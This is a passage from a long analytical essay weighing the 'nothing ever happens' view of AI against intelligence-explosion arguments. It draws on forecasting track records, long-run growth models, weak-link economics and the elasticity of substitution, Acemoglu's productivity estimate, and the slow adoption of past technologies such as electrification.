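When a tool does 80% of the work, speeding it up from 10 to 100 times human speed makes the whole project only about a third faster. The loop can therefore level off while the tool keeps improving. The work left to people also rules out the version of Good's argument in which each round of design takes half as long as the last. If the first round takes a year and people always have a fifth of that work to do, every later round will take at least about ten weeks.

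The law assumes that people and the tool take turns and that the human part stays the same size. But the human part can grow, for example if people have to check the tool's output. It can also shrink as the tool takes over more of the work, and the maximum speedup rises faster as the human share approaches zero. Going from 80% to 90% automation raises the maximum from 5 times to 10 times, while going from 99% to 99.9% raises it from 100 times to 1,000 times. At 100%, human work would no longer limit the speedup, but experiments and factories would still take time.

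People did a substantial part of the work in all five cases, from machine tools to Engelbart's team. The cases are good evidence that partial feedback is common and that its gains are bounded as long as people do that much of the work. They don't show what happens when the human share keeps shrinking, as it may now be doing in AI research. Even a bounded gain could be enormous, since a hundredfold speed-up would fit a century of research into a year.

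## What a track record can and cannot show

No intelligence explosion followed the invention of looms, computers, compilers or EURISKO. Anyone who holds the "nothing ever happens" view still has to explain why this record means that one will not happen in the future. As a forecasting rule, the slogan means betting that things will stay much as they are, which is good advice on most questions.

### Why betting on "nothing" usually pays

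In *The Rage of the AI Guy*, the essayist Freddie deBoer argues that the safest bet is that tomorrow will be more or less like today. He points to many people who expected the world to be transformed in their lifetimes. One was a Xhosa girl in 19th-century southern Africa, whose community killed its cattle to drive out the British and then starved. His modern example is the Human Genome Project, which some futurists thought would let medicine abolish death.

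High-profile predictions about AI have a similar record. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five by September and marked four as misses, including Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The one correct forecast was of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Five predictions chosen for their prominence are a tiny, biased sample, though, and a forecast that comes true a year late still counts as a miss.

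In February 2026 deBoer offered to bet the blogger Scott Alexander, who expects far more from AI, that the US economy would still be "normal" three years later. Arnold Kling's *AI and the Economy* quotes deBoer explaining that he chose economic indicators because terms like "the Singularity" have no scientific definition. The commenter zeshen lists the conditions in *zeshen's shortform*, and they are generous to deBoer. Among other things, they allow unemployment to reach 18% and output per hour to grow by 20% over the three years. That growth is about 6% a year, roughly three times the usual pace, so the trend version of the view would have failed long before deBoer lost the bet.

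Statistical evidence also suggests that people overpay for bets on unlikely events. In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2025) studied the US prediction market Kalshi, where a winning contract pays a dollar, so a price of 5 cents implies a chance of about 5%. They collected some 314,000 prices from 46,282 contracts traded between 2021 and April 2025. Prices were a good guide to the likelihood of events overall, but people who bought contracts for 10 cents or less lost more than 60% of their money on average. In the paper's illustration, a 5-cent contract that wins 3% of the time loses 40% of the stake on average, while a 95-cent contract that wins 98% of the time makes a profit of about 3%. This pattern, which economists call long-shot bias, appeared in every year of the data, though it looked weaker in 2025.

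This bias supports the slogan less than it seems to. It affects cheap contracts on both sides, so someone who pays 3 cents for "No" on a nearly certain event also overpays. It also shrinks quickly as the price rises. A 20-cent contract wins about 19% of the time, according to the straight line that Bürgi and colleagues fit to their data. Their prices all come from the last ten days before a market closed, often on questions such as tomorrow's temperature, which have little in common with questions about the next decade of AI.

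Some people do put the chance of explosive growth near 20%. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records an August wager in which the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from Andrew Ho and the economist Benjamin Moll. MacAskill's side wins if US output per person rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a year, at any time up to the end of 2033. Growth is measured from the peak so that a rebound after a recession doesn't count. The odds are fair if the chance is 20%, so presumably MacAskill's side thinks it is higher and Moll's side thinks it is lower. Long-shot bias as large as Kalshi's would hardly change that figure.

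### Rules that are almost always right

In *Against "Nothing Ever Happens"*, Jacob Zucker accepts that most predicted catastrophes never arrive and that "roughly as before" is a sensible default. He objects to using it for events without a close precedent, because people then tend to wait for proof and get it too late.

His main example is Covid. On January 31, 2020, the news site Vox said on Twitter that the new coronavirus would not become a deadly pandemic. A week later one of its reporters, Kelsey Piper, wrote that too little was known to reassure anybody. She did better than her colleagues by leaving the question open, but she didn't foresee what was coming either. The bad outcome in her article was tens of thousands of deaths, and the virus killed millions.

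Piper had also told her family in early February to plan for quarantine, but she softened her published work because she didn't want to get ahead of health officials. Zucker thinks this is typical, because the person who raises a false alarm faces the consequences alone, while everyone shares the consequences of a missed one. If he is right, published opinion favours "nothing" more than private opinion does, and a reader would need to correct for that.

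Covid is one case, picked because the default failed. A defender of the slogan could cite the bird flu scare of 2005, when the default held. Zucker also cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected 82,000 predictions from 284 experts and found that the experts barely beat chance and did worse than simple extrapolation of recent trends. Zucker takes this as a lesson in humility, but it also partly supports the slogan, because extrapolating the trend in economic growth gives about 2% a year.

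Scott Alexander, writing at Astral Codex Ten, makes a different objection, that a rule can be right nearly all the time and still be useless. He imagines a security guard at a pillow shop that almost nobody wants to rob. Every noise turns out to be the wind, so the guard stops getting up to look. He is now right 99.9% of the time, but the shop could replace him with a rock with "there are no robbers" written on it. A rock could also replace the futurist Alexander imagines, who denies every predicted upheaval and outscores all his rivals.

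In one of these stories, a queen asks her advisers whether a volcano is about to erupt. The chance of an eruption is one in a thousand each year. Some advisers study the lava, and others always say no. An adviser who always says no has about a 61% chance of a perfect record over 500 years, so the queens promote people like that. Suppose an adviser who studies the lava raises the alarm before 80% of eruptions and also in 5% of quiet years. After an alarm, the chance of an eruption is about 1.6%, sixteen times higher than before. Yet more than 98% of these alarms are false, so the adviser looks foolish next to colleagues whose answers give the queen no information.

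Alexander adds that experts who always predict that nothing will happen produce a false consensus. Someone who starts out 99.9% sure that nothing will happen may become 99.999% sure after several experts agree. But if the experts were all applying the same rule, their agreement is no extra evidence. So ten AI sceptics who cite only the failure of past predictions count for about as much as one. A sceptic with an argument about how economies absorb technology adds something beyond that rule. Alexander's stories also give no reason to think that an intelligence explosion is likely. The security guard in one of them, who dismisses every noise as the wind, is almost certainly right on any given night.

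### One chance in seven

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the 18th century how much an unbroken run should count. His rule of succession is:

*chance next time = (past occurrences + 1) ÷ (past trials + 2)*

The rule suits someone who begins with no idea how often an event happens and treats every frequency, from never to always, as equally likely. Before any trials, it gives the event a probability of one half. Each trial without the event lowers that probability, but never to zero.

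Steam power, electricity, the internal combustion engine, the computer and the internet are general-purpose technologies, meaning they have uses throughout the economy. If none of these five set off an explosion, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that the sixth will at (0 + 1) ÷ (5 + 2), or one in seven. Applied to 150 years without an explosion, the rule gives a similar chance, about 14%, of at least one in the next 25 years.

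This isn't a serious forecast. Laplace's rule starts from a chance of one half, which is very high for something as strange as an intelligence explosion. Another common starting assumption, which gives more weight to frequencies near 0% and 100%, yields one in twelve. A longer list of technologies also lowers Laplace's figure, to one in 22 with twenty technologies. But reaching 1% would take 98 technologies without an explosion, and there haven't been that many of comparable importance. So the record alone can't justify being 99% sure that there will be no explosion. That confidence also requires a reason to think explosions are rare or impossible, and that reason needs a separate defense.

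Steam is a doubtful item on the list, because growth was much faster after the steam engine than before it, and a historian could reasonably call that a sharp break. If steam counts as an occurrence, the rule gives two in seven.

### Which past to count

The steam example illustrates the reference-class problem. Any event belongs to many groups of similar cases with different frequencies, and the frequencies alone don't settle which group to use. A large acceleration in growth would be unprecedented compared with the last 150 years, but only unusual compared with the last 10,000.

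Robin Hanson, who doubted that a small AI team could outrun everyone else, thinks the whole world economy might speed up dramatically. Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, describes history as a few long periods, each with its own steady growth rate. One of his models gives these figures:

| Period | Began to dominate | World output doubled every |
|---|---|---|
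| Hunting | 2 million BC | 230,000 years |
| Farming | 4700 BC | 860 years |
| Transition | 1730 | 58 years |
| Industry | 1903 | 15 years |

Farming made growth more than 250 times faster, and industry made it more than 50 times faster again. In this model, if another jump resembled an earlier one, output would double somewhere between every few weeks and every four years. Even doubling every four years means growth of about 19% a year, above the 15% that MacAskill's side needs to win its bet. Hanson's preferred model, which blends the periods more gradually, gives a doubling time of one to three weeks. In the abstract of a later version, he writes that the pattern only "weakly suggests" a new period of this kind within a century.

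Other researchers see one continuous acceleration instead of separate jumps. In *Hyperbolic growth*, AI researcher Paul Christiano lists how long world output took to double each time. The doubling that ended in the year 1000 took 1,000 years. Later ones took 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years. The 15-year doubling ended in 1975, and the next one took 20 years.

The economist Michael Kremer offered an explanation in 1993. More people have more ideas, better techniques feed more people, and the larger population has still more ideas. David Roodman reviews this work in a 2020 article for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy and fits a model of his own to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. Leaving out the random shocks he adds, it comes down to:

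*growth rate = constant × output^B*

If B is zero, output doubles at regular intervals, but if B is above zero, a bigger economy grows faster, so each doubling is quicker than the last. Kremer's figure for population was 1, and Roodman's for output is about 0.55. At that value, each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a little over three times the length of the first. This is called hyperbolic growth, and it has the same arithmetic as the version of Good's argument in which each machine takes half as long to design as the last. Roodman's best estimate is that output becomes infinite in 2047, give or take 16 years. He doesn't believe this will literally happen, and he calls it a paradox that a model that fits the past so well predicts something impossible.

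### Trouble with the ancient figures

Nobody measured world output in 5000 BC. Roodman's series begins with 4 million people multiplied by $400 each, a rough figure for bare subsistence. Until about 1800, growth in "output" in such series is mostly population growth, and historians have guessed much of that. Roodman quotes the compilers of one widely used set of population figures, who admit that they occasionally made numbers up.

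The people who use these long-run figures acknowledge that they are rough. Brad DeLong (2026), whose series both Hanson and Christiano relied on, introduces such figures in the course notes *WEEK 2* as "extremely rough numbers, guesstimates, and guesses". Hanson, in *Testing My Growth Model* on his blog Overcoming Bias, calls the data before and during early farming "pretty poor". In the discussion of Ben Garfinkel's critique, *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman concedes that the data are so bad that elaborate mathematics may be no better than informal argument. Garfinkel thinks that growth within each early era may have been too irregular for any simple curve to fit. Christiano accepts Garfinkel's point that nobody has good enough data to know whether growth was already speeding up before the industrial revolution.

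Better data might not make the forecasts reliable, because extrapolating acceleration also has a bad record. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population. According to Slate Star Codex's *1960* (2019), it matched the data almost perfectly from the Stone Age to 1960. The curve reached infinity on Friday, November 13, 2026, a date they seem to have chosen as a joke. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and then fell by half as families had fewer children, so better techniques no longer led to more people. Hanson's preferred model has also been wrong. If the industrial period had lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming did, the next period would have begun in 1976 or 1996. Roodman's model predicted faster growth after 1990 than occurred, and AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* also finds that growth over the last half-century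 fell far behind the long-term trend.

Even if the figures for 5000 BC are wrong by a factor of two or three, growth was still much slower under hunting than under industry. Large, lasting increases in the growth rate have therefore happened, but two increases are far too few to predict when a third might come.

A better way to choose between the records is to ask what made growth speed up or stay steady, and whether AI changes that. If more minds once made growth faster, and AI can add minds much faster than population growth can, the older record becomes more relevant. If people still limit growth whatever AI does, the last 150 years are the better guide.

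### How recent forecasts have done

Forecasters who were cautious about AI have recently done badly at predicting its capabilities. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scores 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters, people with the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd thinks listeners should have read their "six months" as six to eighteen months.

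Todd was more bullish than most and still guessed low. He expected models to score 32% on the FrontierMath test by the end of 2026, but they had reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. In a survey from December 2024, the median AI researcher thought AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054, but it did so in less than two years. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario widely regarded as extreme, was one of the more accurate forecasts, with events running at 70% to 90% of its pace.

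A scorer's choice of questions affects the result. Todd's review includes several benchmarks, the kind of target AI companies work hardest on, while the Ledger picks the boldest claims it can find. Most bold public predictions could therefore fail to come true by their deadlines even while most forecasters underestimate progress.

Few sceptics commit themselves in enough detail to be scored. Taylor Gordon Lunt (2025), in *My AI Predictions for 2027*, did so in order to disagree with *AI 2027*. The deadline is the end of 2027, and in December 2026 the main predictions stand as follows:

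| Lunt's prediction | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI makes no important scientific breakthroughs, except by accident | Wrong |
| People broadly agree that language models are reaching a plateau | Failing |
| AI does not outperform most AI researchers or coders | In doubt, especially for coders |
| AI can work unsupervised for much longer than in 2025 | Right |
| AI has not fully automated AI research | Holding |
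| AI has not taken a large number of jobs, except in a few fields | Holding |
| "Nothing particularly scary happens" | Too vague to score |

The wrong prediction matters most because it followed directly from Lunt's main argument. Lunt divided thinking into "shallow" work, such as recall and step-by-step calculation, and "deep" work that makes new connections, and argued that language models could do only the shallow kind until researchers replaced their basic design. Lunt didn't count Olympiad problems as a counterexample, since models had seen millions of similar ones. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by its AI agents, to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about fluid flow with a million-dollar prize. Lunt's reply about Olympiad problems doesn't apply to that result.

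But underestimating what AI can do is a different error from wrongly denying an intelligence explosion. Those of Lunt's predictions that are holding up, on automated research and jobs, are the ones closest to the "nothing ever happens" view. Todd likewise finds that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on output or employment by now. Sceptics who thought machines would never do original mathematics were wrong and need a new argument, but those who expected very capable machines and ordinary growth have been right so far.

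Being right about growth up to 2026 is weak evidence for this view, however, because people who expect an intelligence explosion mostly predicted the same thing. Todd argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, but also wrote around that time that most of the economy would probably carry on as normal for a while.

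## Why automating most tasks may raise output only a little

Economic growth can stay ordinary even with very capable machines, as long as the machines do many tasks but not all of them. Most products require many different tasks, and doing more of one rarely makes up for a shortage of another. For example, a bakery that automates its accounting can still sell only as much bread as it can bake.

### Chains, seals and string quartets

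Jones compares production to a chain of twenty links. If someone makes seventeen of them infinitely strong, the chain still breaks at the weakest of the other three. An iPhone, for example, needs design, manufacturing, marketing, shops and customer service, and a failure at any of these steps can destroy much of its value.

In January 1986, cold weather stiffened an O-ring, a rubber seal in one of the space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven astronauts, although nearly everything else on board had worked. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer named a theory of production after the seal. In this theory, a product keeps its full value only if every step goes right, so the steps' chances of success multiply. If each of twenty steps goes right 95% of the time, all twenty go right only 36% of the time. Making seventeen of them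 perfect raises that to 86%, but further work on those seventeen cannot raise it any higher.

The economist William Baumol described a related effect in the 1960s. A string quartet still takes four players about as long to perform as it did in Beethoven's day, while a factory worker now produces many times more. Wages have risen with factory productivity, and an orchestra that didn't match them would lose its players to other jobs. Concerts have therefore become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, and it also affects schools, nursing homes and hairdressers.

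Baumol's cost disease slows growth because an economy's growth rate is an average across industries, weighted by how much people spend on each. Suppose that half of spending goes on goods that machines make 4% more efficiently each year, and half on services that never improve. Productivity then grows by 2% a year. If the goods become so cheap that they account for only a quarter of spending, growth falls to 1%, even though the machines still improve by 4% a year.

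Automation has the opposite effect, because it moves tasks from the slow-growing part of the economy to the fast-growing part. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) shows that the two effects can balance. Growth then stays steady, and the owners of capital receive well under 100% of income, even when machines do nearly all tasks. Work that is "essential and yet hard to improve" limits growth.

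When software automates only part of a job, the people who do the rest can become better paid. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because software would soon read scans better. Jones points out that there are now more radiologists than in 2016 and that they earn more. Reading scans is only part of their job, and faster reading makes the rest of it more valuable. Jones expects the opposite for Uber drivers, because a self-driving car takes over the whole job.

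### The arithmetic of unlimited output

How much weak links limit output depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which economists call sigma (σ). If sigma is zero, tasks are like left and right shoes, and extra units of one are worthless without the other. Suppose one task becomes 10% cheaper than the others. If sigma is 0.3, businesses use only about 3% more of it relative to the others, so its share of spending falls. If sigma is one, they use just enough more to keep its share constant. If sigma is above one, its share rises because businesses can use it in place of the others.

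The mathematics is simplest when sigma is 0.5:

*1 ÷ output = (1 − s) ÷ other tasks + s ÷ automated tasks*

Here *s* is the share of spending that now goes to the tasks AI will automate. Output and the amounts of both groups of tasks are multiples of today's levels, so they all start at one. If AI makes the automated tasks unlimited, the last term shrinks to zero, but the term for the other tasks doesn't change, so output can't exceed 1 ÷ (1 − *s*). If *s* is one third, output can rise by at most half, however much AI improves at the automated tasks. Amdahl's law gives the same cap for a tool that instantly does a third of the work.

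For other values of sigma below one, Jones and Tonetti derive a general formula:

*output is multiplied by (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))*

The result is finite as long as some spending goes to tasks that AI does not automate. As sigma approaches one, the exponent grows without limit. If sigma is one or more, unlimited output of a single task would make the whole economy's output unlimited, which Jones and Tonetti take as a reason to think sigma is below one. The table shows output as a multiple of today's in three cases.

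| Tasks that become unlimited | Share of spending | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Half of all labour | 33% | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 95% of tasks | 95% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP, so unlimited free software would make the country about 2% richer if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, and less than 1% richer if it is 0.3.

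The middle row roughly represents all work that people could do remotely at a computer. Labour receives about two thirds of GDP, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of this pays for such work. At an elasticity of 0.3, making this work unlimited raises output by 19% (their paper prints 18%), which equals about nine years of ordinary growth. The gain is 50% at an elasticity of 0.5 and 238% at 0.75.

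In the last row, people keep 5% of tasks. Jones and Tonetti suggest these might include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Output still becomes 3.6 times as large at an elasticity of 0.3. If that happened over 15 years, growth would average about 9% a year, too fast for either the trend version or the electricity version of the "nothing ever happens" view. So weak links support the view only if AI leaves much more than 5% of the economy to people, or if automation takes many decades.

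The 3.6 figure is probably too high because it is based on 95% of tasks accounting for 95% of spending. By Jones and Tonetti's own estimates, machines did 81% of tasks in 2023, but the machines' owners received only 42% of income, because spending had shifted to the tasks that people still did. If the last 5% of tasks accounted for 30% of spending, automating the other 95% would multiply output by only about 1.7.

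However, the formula keeps the same workers on the remaining tasks, although people who lost their office jobs would look for other work. If all of them moved to the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, labour on those tasks would double. At an elasticity of 0.3, the gain from automating half of all labour would then be 48% instead of 19%. This is a best case, since displaced workers may be less capable in their new jobs, as when a lawyer becomes an electrician.

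Weak links also mean that a failure lowers output more than an equal improvement raises it. Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, quotes two figures from a recent paper by Jones and Tonetti. Making tasks worth 1% of GDP ten times more productive raises output by less than 1%, while making them ten times less productive immediately lowers it by 68%. That loss assumes an elasticity of substitution (sigma) of 0.2, and it shrinks to about 39% if sigma is 0.3. Neely's example is Delta Air Lines, whose system for calculating the weight and balance of its aircraft failed on the Sunday before Thanksgiving in 2026. More than 1,000 flights were late, although crews were able to substitute manual workarounds for the system.

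### Is sigma really below one?

Nobody has measured the elasticity between tasks across a whole economy. The closest substitute is the elasticity between capital and labour, which economists have estimated many times and almost always put below one. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2022 review of these studies by Sebastian Gechert and colleagues, which argues for an average of 0.3. Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval estimate the elasticity at between 0.5 and 0.7, and Alwyn Young at around 0.4 to 0.5.

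Jones and Tonetti treat these numbers as upper limits for substitution between tasks. When machines get cheaper, a business can replace labour with capital by handing a whole task from a person to a machine, but it still needs the task done. Substituting one task for another should therefore be harder than substituting capital for labour. If Jones and Tonetti are wrong and the top estimate of 0.7 applies to tasks, automating half of all labour would raise output by about 158% instead of 19%.

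The other evidence is that the share of income going to computers fell after 2000 as computing got cheaper, as expected if the elasticity is below one. But the share rose during the 1990s, when computing was also getting cheaper, so the data don't support a single value for the elasticity. The data also end before most of the spending on AI data centres.

Both kinds of evidence come from ordinary changes, such as a machine that gets somewhat cheaper each year. The formula applies an elasticity measured on these changes to an economy with unlimited office work. It seems safe to say that sigma has been below one in the past, but much less safe to choose between 0.3 and 0.6 for such an economy.

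### From 0.07 points a year to 5% growth

The best-known low estimate of AI's effect doesn't depend on sigma much at all. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu, who won the Nobel prize in economics that year, calculated that AI would raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. That is less than 0.07 percentage points a year. A Chinese-language essay, 梁 (2026), in *谁想体验一把集体失业？*, explains the method, which uses a theorem that Charles Hulten published in 1978:

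*productivity gain = share of the economy affected × average cost saving*

Acemoglu's inputs, some of which Inc. Russia gives in its report on a more recent essay of his, were roughly these:

1. AI could automate simple office and cognitive tasks that make up about 20% of work in the US economy.
2. Electricity and computers spread slowly, so businesses will automate only about a quarter of this within ten years, or 5% of all work.
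3. The average cost saving on those tasks is 13% or 14%.
4. Multiplying 5% by that saving gives roughly 0.66%.

When cost savings are small, the estimate from Hulten's theorem does not depend on sigma. Acemoglu's estimate is low because he expected AI to take over few tasks in ten years and to save only modest amounts on them. Estimating the effect of AI doing half of all work at a tenth of the cost requires a different calculation, and its result depends heavily on sigma.

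Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel replied to Acemoglu in the same year. According to Jones and Tonetti, Aghion and Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and estimated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times his estimate. That would raise productivity growth from its post-1950 average of 1.2% a year to nearly 2%, which fits the electricity version of the view.

Acemoglu still expects AI to take over about 5% of work in ten years and to raise GDP by about 1.5%. The GDP figure is higher than the productivity figure because businesses would also invest more. Inc. Russia reports that he calls the estimate rough and accepts that models have improved faster than he expected. He still thinks the estimate is broadly holding up, because few applications are both easy to adopt and able to change how businesses produce things.

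Official forecasts for the next decade are similarly modest. Faster, Please!'s *AI's phony war?* reports that the Congressional Budget Office and the Federal Reserve both project US growth below 2% a year, and that Goldman Sachs expects just over 2%. Other economists now predict larger gains. A July 2026 working paper by Benjamin Verschuere and Angus Cameron, which Brothers Judd Blog's *SUBTRACTING LABOR AND ENERGY COSTS…* (2026) quotes in summary, predicts a long-run gain of roughly $2 trillion, or about 6% of US output, and the loss of about 20 million American jobs.

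Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and 4% or 5% a much more reasonable baseline. They suggest first asking how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate. Even being twice as rich by then would take growth of only 4.7% a year. One of their reasons for doubting double-digit growth is Baumol's point that spending may not stay high on the things AI makes cheap. Growth of 4% or 5% would still refute the trend version and exceed what most holders of the electricity version expect.

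Imas is director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, and Jones has been on leave from Stanford as a paid employee of Anthropic since June 30, 2026. Anthropic approached Jones after his article on weak links had reached the proof stage. If their employers' interests affect their judgment at all, one would expect those interests to make their forecasts larger.

Even sceptics sometimes overlook weak links. An October 2026 op-ed in The Korea Times, *From AI boom to economic bust*, argues that if AI doubled productivity in manufacturing, law and banking, which make up about 20% of the economy, total output would rise by "only" 20%. That is true only if people would value twice as much legal work, for example, at today's hourly price. If the elasticity of substitution between these sectors and the rest of the economy were one, the gain would be about 15%, and at 0.5 it would be about 11%.

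### Quiggin's knife-edge

The Australian economist John Quiggin reaches a similar conclusion by looking at what people buy. In *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026), he writes that while reading Moll and Imas he realised he had already sketched the relevant analysis in *Singularity draft review* (2005). That piece reviewed a book in which the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted a singularity from the steady doubling of computing power.

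Quiggin accepted the doubling and asked what people would do with the extra computing power. They might do mostly the same things as before at almost no cost. Computing would then take a shrinking share of spending and eventually add nothing to growth. Or digital methods might take over one industry after another, as they had with photography and music, and each industry would then improve as fast as computing. Quiggin estimated that progress in telecommunications jumped from 4% or 5% a year to 70% around 1990 for the kinds of communication that could go digital.

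The outcome depends on the elasticity of demand for computing, meaning how much more of it people buy when its price falls. For something that takes a small share of spending, this elasticity is nearly equal to sigma. If it is above one, computing's share of spending rises as computing gets cheaper, and growth speeds up across the whole economy. Growth is steady only if the elasticity is very close to one, which Quiggin calls a knife-edge. If it is below one, computing's share falls as computing gets cheaper. Computing that takes 3% of spending and improves by 30% a year adds about 0.9 percentage points to growth, but if its share fell to 1%, the same rate of improvement would add only 0.3 points.

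One reason the elasticity might stay near one, Quiggin suggested, is that many problems may be like weather forecasting, where each equal gain in accuracy takes a much larger increase in computation than the last. In 2005 he thought the elasticity was a bit above one, and he did not rule out very fast growth.

In *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026), a follow-up from late November, he writes that the IT share of the economy has stayed broadly constant for decades. He finds it "a bit more plausible" that AI will transform fields such as coding and mathematics and leave others largely unchanged than that it will take over the economy, though he adds that nobody can tell for sure. If AI's effects are limited in this way, most of the money invested in giant data centres will be lost. His argument also challenges the view that steady growth is the natural state of affairs, because growth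 on a knife-edge stays steady only through luck or a supply of new technologies.

In Overcoming Bias' *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, Hanson argues that a country could not get rich by training everyone in mathematics and selling mathematical advice to the world, because there is too little demand for it. An AI industry that improved quickly at mathematics and coding but little else would have the same problem. Hanson adds that the total pay of software engineers has not noticeably risen, although he would expect it to if AI had made them much more productive. That evidence is ambiguous, because total pay could also stay flat if AI did a growing share of the coding and businesses paid AI companies for it.

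### Ways around a weak link

All these calculations assume a fixed set of tasks, although some of today's tasks, such as entering data into a spreadsheet, did not always exist. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a new task is another step that can hold up production, so adding tasks could easily lower output. They therefore treat an invention as a new way to do an old task. For example, farmers first tilled the soil by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a tractor guided by GPS. They also explored a version in which new goods require new tasks. It gave many of the same predictions, but they left it out because it made the model much more complicated.

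Leaving out new goods matters because people can shift their spending to them even if nobody automates what they used to buy. A commenter called mkl made this point in 2005 under John Q's original post on the knife-edge, arguing that computers may never improve bowling, but if people play Xbox instead, the effect on the economy is the same. If AI leads to products that are in high demand and can be made entirely by machines, the automated share of spending will rise even if kindergartens don't change. But new products can also bring new weak links, such as computer repair, which nobody needed in 1930.

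Businesses can also redesign work so that they no longer need a scarce task. Ports once depended on dockers who could stack sacks, barrels and crates in a ship's hold. From the 1950s, shipping companies packed goods into standard steel boxes that a crane could lift, which eliminated most of the stacking without anyone building a robot to do it. Someone looking at a list of dockers' tasks in 1950 would have thought shipping much harder to automate than it was.

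Economists' estimates of the elasticity already include some of this, because they come from real businesses that were free to reorganise. But reorganising takes time, so the elasticity is probably higher over thirty years than over three. In the table, raising the elasticity from 0.3 to 0.5 more than doubles the gain from automating half of all labour.

Some tasks will not be automated however they are redesigned, because customers want a person to do them. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Imas predicts that these "relational" services will stay scarce when much else no longer is. Patel doubts that people serving other people could ever be a big part of the economy. A large relational sector would slow measured growth, but it would be an unusual bottleneck, because people would be choosing to spend their money on it while machines made most other things cheaply.

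The remaining objection is that researchers can focus on the weak links. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) points out that new ideas in Jones and Tonetti's model improve all tasks according to a fixed pattern. In reality, the scarcest tasks are the most expensive, so inventors have the most to gain from automating them. The essay also suggests counting AI agents as digital workers, whose numbers can grow much faster than the human workforce. It questions the assumption that a person and a machine never do a task jointly. If AI makes a nurse or an electrician faster at a bottleneck task, that task can improve without full automation.

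These are good criticisms, though the essay concedes that suggesting extensions is much easier than building a model that includes them. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* describes similar research suggesting that bottleneck tasks may face the highest risk of automation. If that is right, the workers who are valuable now because they do those tasks would be the next to lose their jobs, and there could be runaway growth.

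High rewards don't guarantee quick results, however. Driving is a huge market, and driverless cars first completed a desert race organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in 2005. More than twenty years later, people still do most of the driving. Cheap AI researchers might have sped up progress, but they would still have needed test cars, roads and regulators' permission.

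## Why adoption takes longer than invention

A machine that can do a task adds nothing to output until somebody puts it to work, which took decades with earlier technologies. People who hold the "nothing ever happens" view can therefore accept very fast progress inside AI laboratories and still expect slow change outside them.

The Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan made the best-known version of this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, in April 2025. They put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform most work, but over decades, and they think people can stay in control of it throughout. This is close to the electricity version of the "nothing ever happens" view. The political scientist Yascha Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, fairly objects that anything on the scale of electricity still sounds rather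 abnormal.

### From laboratory to workplace

Kapoor and Narayanan divide the path from a new method to a changed economy into stages, each with its own speed limit. Slides that Narayanan presented at a World Bank conference use programming as the example:

| Stage | Example from programming | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Researchers crowd around the same popular ideas |
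| Products | Code editors with built-in AI | A model that usually works is not yet reliable enough to sell |
| Early use | Individuals building simple apps | People need time to learn, and some mistakes are dangerous |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

Products also improve through use, but this improvement is slow outside a laboratory. The program AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself. Driverless cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving, which supplied data for better software. But this took over two decades, because nobody could safely speed it up by putting thousands of unreliable cars on the road.

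The main historical example is the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. Some owners replaced the engine with an electric motor, kept the belts, and gained little. The large gains came once factories could send power wherever they needed it and arrange machines in the order of production, which also meant training and managing workers differently. This took about 40 years after Thomas Edison's first power station opened.

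In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David offered this history as an explanation of Solow's paradox. He blamed the delay largely on old buildings. In a passage that *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* quotes, he explained that it did not pay to replace a factory that still worked.

The delay from replacing buildings mostly doesn't apply to AI, since a law firm can subscribe to a model without rebuilding its offices. The comparison is also weaker if AI is cheap enough. An electric motor attached to the old belts did the same job as the steam engine at a similar cost, so it saved little. An AI system that did a clerk's whole job for a tenth of the pay would save money even before the firm reorganised. Electrification is therefore good evidence that reorganising takes decades, but weaker evidence that the gains from AI depend on reorganising first.

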